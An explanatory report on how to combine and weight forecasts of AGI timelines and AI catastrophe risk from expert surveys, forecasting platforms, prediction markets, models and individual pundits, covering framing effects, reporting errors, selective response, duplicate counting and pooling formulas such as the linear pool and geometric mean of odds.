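# Excluding or down-weighting low-quality sources when combining estimates of AI timelines and AI risk

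## What is being combined, and the choice to be made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Estimates of when it will arrive, and of how likely it is to lead to catastrophe, come from surveys of researchers, forecasts that volunteers post on websites, betting markets, models that extrapolate trends, and numbers that prominent people give in essays or interviews. Someone who has to plan around AI usually wants to combine these into one figure. In this report, that person is the aggregator, and a source is anything that supplies an estimate.

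Some sources will look weak to the aggregator. A survey may be three years old in a fast-changing field, or a panel may have forecast elections very well but know little about machine learning. The aggregator can drop a weak source, give it less weight, or treat it like the rest. This choice can change the result considerably, because estimates published in 2026 alone range from 2027 to 2050, though not all are for the same milestone.

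### How each kind of source turns opinions into a number

In a one-off expert survey, each respondent answers once. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polls people who have published at leading AI conferences. Respondents give a few points on a curve, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of some milestone. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's points and average the curves. If three respondents put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% and the median is 20%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates switching from the average to the median as having a high impact on the combined curve, but expresses very low confidence that the switch is an improvement.

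The 2023 round had a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, this was 13 years earlier than the median of a survey conducted one year before. AI Impacts ran a newer round in December 2024 with over 1,000 researchers. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved maths problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054, but that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

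Other surveys question different groups. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, conducted one for *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the Institute's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the respondents' median best guess for AGI was 2032, and the median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lets volunteers take part in its survey. The median of their individual medians for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

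The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same people to track how their views change. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. For the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast whether, before 2100, a majority of panelists will agree that such a system exists. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability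 at 80% and, supposing it happens, gave 2050 as the median year. The superforecasters gave 2047.

Anyone can register on a forecasting platform, post a forecast and revise it later, and the site computes a running median of the current forecasts. The main AGI question on Metaculus has about 1,900 forecasters. In the second half of 2026 its median was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. In June the median was February 2033, so it moved by more than two years within months. Questions on the site don't usually draw that many forecasters. Only 17 people had forecast world GDP per person five years after AGI, counting digital people, and the site displays their median in the same format as the AGI question's.

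Prediction markets replace the median with a price. A contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. People on Manifold trade with play money, whereas Kalshi is a regulated betting exchange (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). Real money gives people a reason to be right, but it distorts prices on distant events. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 46 cents today for a contract that will certainly pay a dollar in twenty years, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Sarma and colleagues, whose review covers crowd platforms and markets under one heading, wrote in early 2026 that central estimates from prediction markets fell in the 2030s.

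An explicit model computes a date from assumptions that other people can inspect. The AI Futures Project built one using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original version of the model used those measurements to set how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, an "Automated Coder" would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so capable that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the August update, the group improved its modelling and evidence base, and the forecast dates barely changed.

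Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts a lot in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and the group derived from this an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Even the group's most aggressive model forecast, less than three months old, had given under 4% to a speed-up that large by that month. The group therefore kept the model's parameter ranges and discarded every simulated trajectory that failed to match the new estimate. The milestone this time was a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The filtered model had a median of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters then applied their own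 judgment, and all of them think the milestone will more likely than not arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their headline forecast therefore combines a model's output with opinion, so an aggregator who classifies it as a model forecast would be only partly right.

Named individuals usually publish a number with no procedure that others could repeat. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several such numbers from the weeks after the METR report. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Some of the starkest risk estimates also come from individuals. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

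### Where the timeline figures stand

| Kind of source | Who | When | Milestone | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | AI researchers, via Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| One-off survey | National security professionals, Institute for Security and Technology | 2026 | AGI | Median best guess 2032 |
| Standing panel | LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI at professional level, by the panel's own later verdict | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
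| Platform | Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI, robotics included | Median November 2030 |
| Prediction markets | Several, via Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI, definitions vary | 2030s |
| Model plus judgment | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Named individual | Dwarkesh Patel, via Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

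Differences in wording explain only some of this spread. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a question that used the same definition of AGI as Metaculus. Their median estimate was a 25% chance by 2048, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The Metaculus crowd now gives a 25% chance by March 2028, twenty years sooner. Part of that gap is due to timing, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. LEAP's expert figure also predates the November METR report by half a year.

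The choice of which sources to include can shift a combined estimate by years. Four medians in the table refer to something like AGI: 2047, 2032, 2050 and, for Metaculus, 2030. Their average is about 2040. Excluding the 2023 survey because of its age lowers the average to 2037, and also excluding the LEAP panel, because it answered before the METR report, lowers it to 2031. Two exclusions that sound defensible therefore make the result nine years earlier. This calculation is only an illustration, since medians for different milestones should not be averaged this way in a real estimate.

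### Probabilities, odds and scores

Odds and log-odds are two ways of writing a probability that matter for combining estimates. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, o = p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(o). Converting the odds back to a probability gives p = o / (1 + o).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
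|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale. A drop from 1% to 0.1% is less than one percentage point but lowers the log-odds by 2.3, while a rise of the same size from 50% raises them by less than 0.04. This matters most for catastrophe estimates, where one source may put the risk at 1% and another at 0.1%.

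A timeline forecast is a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by each year. The Metaculus figures of 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036 are three points on such a curve. At any one date, the curve gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which the aggregator can express as odds.

The LEAP figures are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. The conditional probabilities are 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the unconditional curve reaches 50% after 2050, or around 2057 by linear interpolation. This is rough, since each published figure is a separate median across panelists. The panel's experts therefore give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or odds of 1 to 4, while the Metaculus crowd gives more than 75%, or odds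 above 3 to 1.

Judging a source requires resolved questions, meaning questions whose answers are now known. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a median estimate of 54.7% for how full Italy's gas storage would be on 15 May 2026, and the actual figure was 54.26%. With enough such questions, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen.

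A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose that five of ten events happen. Ann gives every event a 50% chance, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless for telling the events apart. Ben gives 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. He is just as well calibrated and far more informative. The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. Ann scores 0.25, as does anyone who always says 50%. Ben scores 0.04 on each of his eight good forecasts and 0.64 on each of his two bad ones, for an average of 0.16.

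### Exclusion and down-weighting on one scale

Suppose the aggregator gives each source a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to one. Equal weighting gives each of n sources a weight of 1/n. Down-weighting keeps a source in the pool but gives it less weight than the others. Exclusion is the extreme case, in which a source gets zero weight because it fails some stated threshold.

An aggregator might have three trusted sources, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40% for AGI by some date, and a doubtful fourth at 90%. A linear pool combines them by taking a weighted arithmetic average of the four probabilities.

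| Weight of the doubtful source, relative to each of the others | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0 (exclusion) | 30% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 (equal weighting) | 45% |

Giving the weak source a tenth of a vote instead of none changes the combined estimate by only two percentage points in this case. The choice between half a vote and a full one matters more. If sources below a quality threshold are excluded, a source just below it counts for nothing while one just above it counts in full. Graded weights avoid this abrupt change, but the aggregator must then decide how much worse the weak source is, and often nobody knows.

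Informal reviewers make the same choice without writing the weights down. The 80,000 Hours review lists the failings of five groups of forecasters, then concludes "I put some weight on all the groups".

Equal weighting is not fully neutral, because someone must first decide what counts as one source. If Metaculus and Patel each count as one source, 1,900 forecasters get the same weight as one podcast host. If each person counts once, the Metaculus forecasters far outweigh everyone else. Sources also overlap. Eli Lifland helped lead Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters that 80,000 Hours lists as a separate source, and he is also first author of the AI Futures Project's update. An aggregator who gives both full weight partly counts the same opinion twice. Reducing their weights for that reason is not a judgment about their quality.

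### Why AI is a hard case

AGI has not arrived by the definitions that the main forecasts use, so nobody has a score on the question itself. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check a forecast every day, and after a year the Brier score is evidence of skill. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Even the arrival of AGI would resolve only one question. A forecaster who had said 90% by that date would score 0.01 and one who had said 10% would score 0.81, but a single event cannot separate skill from luck. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be alive to score them if it happened.

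The aggregator therefore has to infer quality from other evidence, such as a source's record on other subjects, its knowledge of AI, or its results on nearer AI questions that have resolved. These criteria can rank the same sources in opposite orders. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated that progress most, while the leaders of AI companies, who have obvious commercial reasons to exaggerate, overestimated it only slightly. Filtering by general forecasting record would keep the superforecasters and might well cut the company leaders, whereas filtering by recent accuracy on AI would do the reverse.

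Todd's comparisons are also less independent of one another than they appear. Benchmark scores, company revenue and results in mathematics all ran ahead of most forecasts during the same period of fast progress, so a habitually optimistic forecaster would have done well on all of them, even without any insight into AI.

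## Making the estimates comparable before judging them

An estimate that looks weak because it is far from all the others is quite often an answer to a different question, or was reported wrongly. Giving it a low weight doesn't solve this. If a survey asked about the wrong milestone, halving its weight still leaves an irrelevant number affecting the combined estimate.

The aggregator should therefore sort out such defects before weighting anything. Some estimates can be repaired, for example by going back to the raw answers. Others are good answers to a different question, and the aggregator should save them for that question rather than exclude them as low-quality, since their sources may be excellent. Defects that cannot be corrected, such as doubts about who chose to reply, are real quality problems, and the aggregator should account for them in the weighting.

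### Different milestones

An older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom uses the same label as AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence", for an easier milestone. Their questionnaire, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defines it as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". An AI that did 60% of jobs at an ordinary level would meet that definition but fall far short of AI Impacts' definition, which requires outperforming humans at every task. Müller and Bostrom collected the answers in 2012 and 2013, although the current version of the paper is dated 2025. The shared label could lead someone to plot these surveys as one trend line, which would be a mistake. Sarma and colleagues define the term correctly in their summary but in one place give Müller and Bostrom's wording for the AI Impacts survey.

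Sarma and colleagues also separate three things forecasters may mean: technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. Sorting sources this way catches many mismatches. For example, the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher is a capability inside one company, whereas the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's AGI has to be for sale at a limited cost, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it exists.

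Machines that can do every task, including physical work, should arrive no earlier than machines that can do 90% of non-physical tasks. On definitions alone, then, the AI Impacts figure should be later than the LEAP figure. But the AI Impacts figure is 2047, while the LEAP figure is 2050, or roughly 2057 without the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The two groups therefore disagree by more than their medians suggest. Some of the gap may come from LEAP's other conditions, since a capable system could exist for a while before companies sell it cheaply and most of the panel accepts it as AGI.

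Conditions are easier to repair than milestones. For example, the Superhuman AI Researcher forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown. An aggregator who wants an unconditional figure can use

P(by 2027) = P(by 2027 | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(by 2027 | slowdown) × P(slowdown).

Suppose the three inputs are a 60% chance of the outcome without a slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and an 80% chance of no slowdown. The unconditional estimate is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 50%. The aggregator has to get the 80% from somewhere and should state the source.

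Converting a date for that milestone into a date for AGI requires an estimate of the lag between them, which is one of the things forecasters disagree about most. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Eli Lifland, who has short timelines, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, differ over whether gains on benchmarks will lead to broad effects on society. An aggregator who adds a one-year lag to Lifland's date has implicitly taken his side in this disagreement. Without a defensible lag, it's better to use the forecast only for questions about the automation of AI research and leave it out of the AGI pool.

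Matching the milestones won't remove all disagreement, and weights are meant to address what remains. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### The same milestone in different words

The AI Impacts surveys provide an unusually clean test of wording because they randomly assign respondents to question variants. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation that way, which AI Impacts calls "full automation of labor". Occupations consist of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the full account of the 2023 survey, reports far later estimates for the second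 event.

| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two dates are 10 years apart at the 10% point and 69 years apart at the 50% point. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, which is a question about feasibility. Both dates answer nearly the same question, and most of the difference comes from the wording. An aggregator who accepted the deployment explanation would wrongly set the later date aside as an answer to a different question.

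AI Impacts also varies the form of the answer. Some respondents get the fixed-probabilities wording throughout, and give the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Others get the fixed-years wording throughout, and give the probability that it will have happened after certain numbers of years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years within the same definition.

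Since neither wording is the correct one, it makes sense to combine them. By linear interpolation, the full-automation answers give about a 15% chance by 2047, while the other question gives 50%. The plain average is about a third. The reanalysis published by AI Impacts, which pooled the raw answers to both questions in both answer forms, gave a lower chance still, 20% by 2048, rising to 80% by 2103. A headline of "2047" therefore rests on only one of two questions that should logically agree, the one with the earlier answers.

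AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 survey, with "sooner than we thought" in its headline. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year, so the latest survey has the same two milestones and two answer forms, and any single median from it needs the same adjustment as the 2047 figure.

Marking AI Impacts down for these gaps would be a mistake, because its staff found them by testing for them. A survey with a single wording probably has the same weakness, but its readers can't see it. The effect on risk estimates can be even larger. A 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an earlier study by the Institute in which respondents estimated the odds of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages had a median of 5%. Those who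 answered as "1 in X", and were given the probabilities of some other events as examples, had a median of roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. For questions like that, the aggregator needs to know how people entered their answers before deciding whether two risk estimates disagree.

### Reporting errors

The same post mainly discussed a mistake in how the Forecasting Research Institute had described its own data. In November 2025 the Institute published results from the first three waves of its expert panel. It wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance to a slow one. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days.

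A reader compared this text with the survey question and found that it left out a qualifier. The question asked which scenario would match reality best, and few would expect every detail of any scenario to come true. The Institute said it would correct this. The reader then noticed a more serious error. The panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The Institute rewrote the passage to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario as the closest match.

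An expected vote share is easily confused with a probability of winning. Somebody who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, two panelists can both expect about 23% of their colleagues to choose "rapid" but disagree about the chance of a majority for it. A panelist who is certain that the share will be 23% gives almost no chance to a rapid verdict. Another might see a 46% chance that just over half choose "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody does. A forecast share of 23% is therefore compatible with any probability of a majority verdict from zero to about 46%.

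The right response is to correct the label and exclude the figure, since a vote share doesn't belong in a pool of probabilities. This is no reason to distrust the panelists. The Institute's AGI question from 2026 doesn't have this problem, because the panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

Aggregators should read the questionnaire as well as the summary. The Institute's full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), prints the survey questions in an appendix, so any reader could compare the two. At least one other website hosts the report, and a copy made before a correction keeps the old sentence, so an aggregator should take the figure from the Institute's current version and note the date.

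### Who answered

An estimate can be unsuitable for pooling because of who was surveyed, even if the question was good. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk, which used an adapted version of one of AI Impacts' extinction questions. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the original question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly, offered bands instead of a free number, and asked more than two years later. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and that alone could produce a large gap. The figure is useful for studying audiences, but it should be left out of the pool because weighting can't make this group a sample of researchers.

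The AI Impacts surveys raise a subtler version of the same problem. In 2023 the team invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, around 20,000 people, and about 15% took part. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a named example, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who read the questions and declined to answer them.

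Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so people from the AI safety community can't make up much of the sample. Among those who had thought about it little or very little, the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

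How much this should reassure an aggregator depends on which group is missing. About 5% of those who started the survey did not finish it. AI Impacts assumed the worst case, in which these were exactly the least worried 5%. The true median would then be the current 47.5th percentile, so the median estimate would still be 5%, and even in this case the drop-outs do not change it. The same test is useless for the 85% who never took part, because if all of them were less worried than every respondent, the true median could be close to zero.

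Based on a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts guessed that up to 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone contacted, stayed away because of their opinions. If all of these people put the risk at zero and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, because (50 − 8.5) / 91.5 is roughly 0.45. According to AI Impacts, the answer at that percentile is still 5% for the questions it checked. If half of the non-respondents had stayed away for that reason, the true median would drop to about the 13th percentile, which would probably be below 5%. The 5% median therefore depends on a guess about non-respondents, though the guess would have to be very wrong to change it.

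Reweighting is the usual remedy for an unbalanced sample. Each group gets a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Women made up about 10% of the researchers contacted in 2023 and responded at about 66% of the average rate, so they were about 6.6% of the sample. Their weight would be 10 / 6.6, or about 1.5. They also expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. If their mean estimate of extinction risk were 10 percentage points below the men's, reweighting would lower the overall mean by only about a third of a percentage point. Researchers who studied in Asia as undergraduates were also under-represented, responding at 84% of the average rate, and they expected machine intelligence sooner and gave higher extinction estimates. Correcting for this would shorten the timelines and raise the risk estimates, which is the opposite of what most critics suspect.

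These corrections work only for traits researchers can observe in people who didn't reply, such as gender or place of study. They also rely on the people who answered in each group thinking like those who didn't. If sceptical women and sceptical men both ignore the invitation, weighting by gender can't correct for their absence. LEAP's sample of the American public has a similar limit. The Institute reweights it to match the national population, but it consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier studies, who may follow AI news more closely than other Americans of the same age and education.

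Selective response is therefore a quality problem that varies in severity, and the aggregator has to account for it when weighting surveys. AI Impacts points to a rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger but had a response rate of 4%, with no reported attempt to measure who was missing. Weighting by size alone would favor the weaker survey.

### Missing parts of a distribution

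Many sources publish only a median and perhaps one other point, while the pool may need a probability for another year, such as 2029 or 2045. A curve fitted to the published points can supply that probability. AI Impacts fits gamma distributions to its respondents' answers, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, shape and scale, and describes a waiting time that can't be negative. The research group Epoch AI used curves in much the same way when it reviewed published timelines.

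The answers from national security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey make a simple test case. Their median dates for AGI were 2032 as a best guess and 2040 with 90% confidence. Counting from 2026, we can treat these as a 50% chance of AGI within six years and a 90% chance within fourteen. We can then fit both a gamma curve and a lognormal curve, which assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.

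| Probability | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by | late 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 25% by | mid-2029 | late 2029 |
| 50% by (given) | 2032 | 2032 |
| 90% by (given) | 2040 | 2040 |
| 99% by | about 2050 | about 2054 |

The choice of curve shifts the early dates by a few months and the last one by four years. Filling in values between known points, or just before the first one, is harmless here, but any value beyond the last point depends mostly on which curve the aggregator chose.

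Another flaw of these curves is that they always climb to 100%. Someone who gives a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50 may well believe that the milestone will never arrive, but the fitted curve will still produce a date by which its probability reaches 50%. LEAP avoids this by asking separately whether AGI will come before 2100. With other sources, the aggregator can cap the curve below 100% if the respondent hinted that the milestone might never arrive.

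When a source offers only a median, any spread has to come from elsewhere, such as the average spread of the other sources. This is acceptable if the aggregator discloses it, but only the median then comes from the source. A remark such as Patel's "by 2030" is even less informative because it has no stated probability. The aggregator can treat it as a median, with low weight because that is a guess, or leave it out. Coarse groupings also lose information. Epoch AI sorted respondents by whether they expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Someone with a median of 2031, as Lifland had at one point, would fall in the later group, although most people would call that a short timeline.

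### Records that should simply go

Some records add no usable opinion and should be dropped. If a person submits a survey twice, the aggregator should keep one answer. If someone gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and 40% by 2045, the answer is impossible, because the chance that AGI has already arrived can't fall over time. The respondent may have swapped the two numbers, so the researchers can ask, and they should drop the answer if that doesn't resolve it.

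Forecasting platforms sometimes annul a question because its wording turned out to be ambiguous or the data source meant to settle it disappeared. Forecasts on an annulled question can't be scored, so the question should be removed from every forecaster's record. Dropping it for some sources and guessing an outcome for others would bias the comparison.

Apparent gaps need checking first, though. Only about a quarter of respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered the question about extinction within a hundred years, because AI Impacts had randomly given the other three quarters one of two similar questions. All three versions had medians of 5% or 10%. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. An aggregator who discarded the other three quarters as incomplete would have thrown out most of the survey.

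Whoever cleans the data should write the exclusion rules before looking at the answers, and shouldn't treat an answer as invalid just because it is extreme. O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded 20% of their *completed* surveys. They may have had good reasons, but readers can't tell whether the exclusions favoured one opinion unless they know the rule and the result with those surveys included.

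### One opinion counted twice

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how one source can be mistaken for several. AI Impacts collected the answers in October 2023, the preprint came out in January 2024, and the journal version followed in October 2025. That month PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented the survey as newly released. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues called it the most recent large-scale expert survey and cited it with the 2025 date. A careless search could turn up three sources that give 2047, all based on this one survey.

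If the rest of the pool is two medians, 2032 and 2030, the average is about 2036 when the survey is counted once and about 2041 when it is counted three times. The five-year shift comes entirely from the repeated counting, which gives extra weight to the oldest data in the pool. Recording when people answered, as well as the publication date, is enough to catch this.

Separate surveys can include some of the same people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed 296 people in 2019, including some who had already taken part in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The newly contacted respondents put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which didn't differ significantly from the 2016 result. Because they were different people, their agreement counts as new evidence. The recontacted respondents are useful for seeing how opinions change, but when estimates are combined, their latest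 answers should replace their earlier ones. Likewise, each new round of a survey series should replace the previous one.

It is much harder to adjust for estimates from people who read the same things. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, markets and models as independent approaches, and treat their shared move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal for that reason. That independence is doubtful, because Metaculus forecasters and market traders could read the METR estimate behind the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, and then the forecast itself. When several sources rely on one measurement, an error in it will affect them all, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The aggregator can at least trace each estimate back to its main evidence and give those with the same basis one shared weight.

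| Defect | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Different milestone | Definitions differ even if labels match | Set aside, or convert with a stated lag |
| Framing | Random groups answer differently | Repair by combining the wordings |
| Reporting error | Summary and questionnaire disagree | Repair, then check that the figure still fits the pool |
| Audience that chose itself | People came because of the topic | Set aside |
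| Selective response to a survey | Low response rate, few checks on who is missing | Reweight for known traits, pass the rest on to weighting |
| Missing part of a distribution | Only one or two published points | Repair near those points, pass on guesses far beyond them |
| Invalid record | Duplicate, impossible or annulled | Drop by a rule written in advance |
| Copied opinion | Same respondents, data or survey date | Merge and count once |

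## Pooling formulas and what a weak source does to them

Once the estimates refer to the same event, the aggregator needs a formula to combine them. It makes sense to choose the formula before deciding which sources are weak, because it determines how far a weak source can move the result. The common choices are the linear pool, the geometric mean of odds and the median. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed the early theory, and researchers still don't agree on which formula is best.

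### The three formulas

Suppose that source number i gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and that the weights add up to one. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The geometric mean of odds averages the log-odds and then converts back. If oᵢ is pᵢ written as odds,

ln(O) = w₁ ln(o₁) + w₂ ln(o₂) + … + wₙ ln(oₙ), and P = O / (1 + O)

To find the weighted median, the aggregator sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order. The median is the estimate at which the running total first passes one half. If the total is exactly one half at some estimate, the usual convention is to take the midpoint between that estimate and the next.

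With two equally weighted sources at 10% and 50%, the linear pool gives 30%. The odds are 1/9 and 1, and their geometric mean is 1/3, so the geometric mean of odds gives 25%. The median is also 30%, because the median of two estimates is their average.

Averaging probabilities suits the Brier score, and averaging log-odds suits the logarithmic score. An aggregator who picked one of the two sources (10% and 50%) at random and adopted its forecast would have an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happened and 0.13 if it didn't. Reporting 30% instead scores 0.49 or 0.09, which is better by 0.04 either way, and no other number guarantees as large a gain. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the number that guarantees the largest gain is 25%. The logarithmic score sharply separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, which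 the Brier score hardly does, so an aggregator who cares about that difference has a reason to average log-odds.

### For and against the linear pool

The linear pool keeps probabilities adding up to 100%. Suppose three sources divide their probability between AGI before 2030, AGI in the 2030s, and AGI later or never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The linear pool gives each period a third, which adds up to 100%. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, and the median gives each 25%, for a total of 75%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same numbers, for three abstract events, to argue for the linear pool. The aggregator can rescale the figures to add up to 100%, but then the probability of AGI before 2030 depends on whether anyone asked about the other periods.

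The philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) present in *Opinion Pooling* a theorem that generalises this advantage. According to the theorem, linear pools are the only formulas that match the sources whenever they all agree on a probability and that make the pooled probability of an event depend only on the sources' probabilities for that event.

A weighted average of probabilities needs to give each source the same weight on every question. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that weights which vary between events can break the rules of probability, so an aggregator can't safely trust one source more on the near term and another more on the long term. Say one source gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 and 45% by 2040, and another gives 10% and 20%. If the first source gets nine-tenths of the weight for 2030 and the second gets nine-tenths for 2040, the pooled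 chance is 37% by 2030 and 22.5% by 2040, which is impossible.

The linear pool is also the right formula when exactly one of several models is correct and nobody knows which. If three models of AI progress rest on incompatible assumptions and each has a one-in-three chance of being correct, the probability of AGI by some date is the unweighted average of their outputs. Surveys and forecasting platforms are different from this case because each respondent has already tried to take the rival views into account.

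The main objection to the linear pool is that it is underconfident whenever calibrated sources disagree. Ann, the forecaster from earlier, gives every event a 50% chance and is calibrated but useless. Suppose Carla is also calibrated, but gives 90% to half of the events and 10% to the rest. Their linear pool gives 70% to Carla's first group, yet 90% of those events happen. The geometric mean of odds gives 75%, which is also too low but less so.

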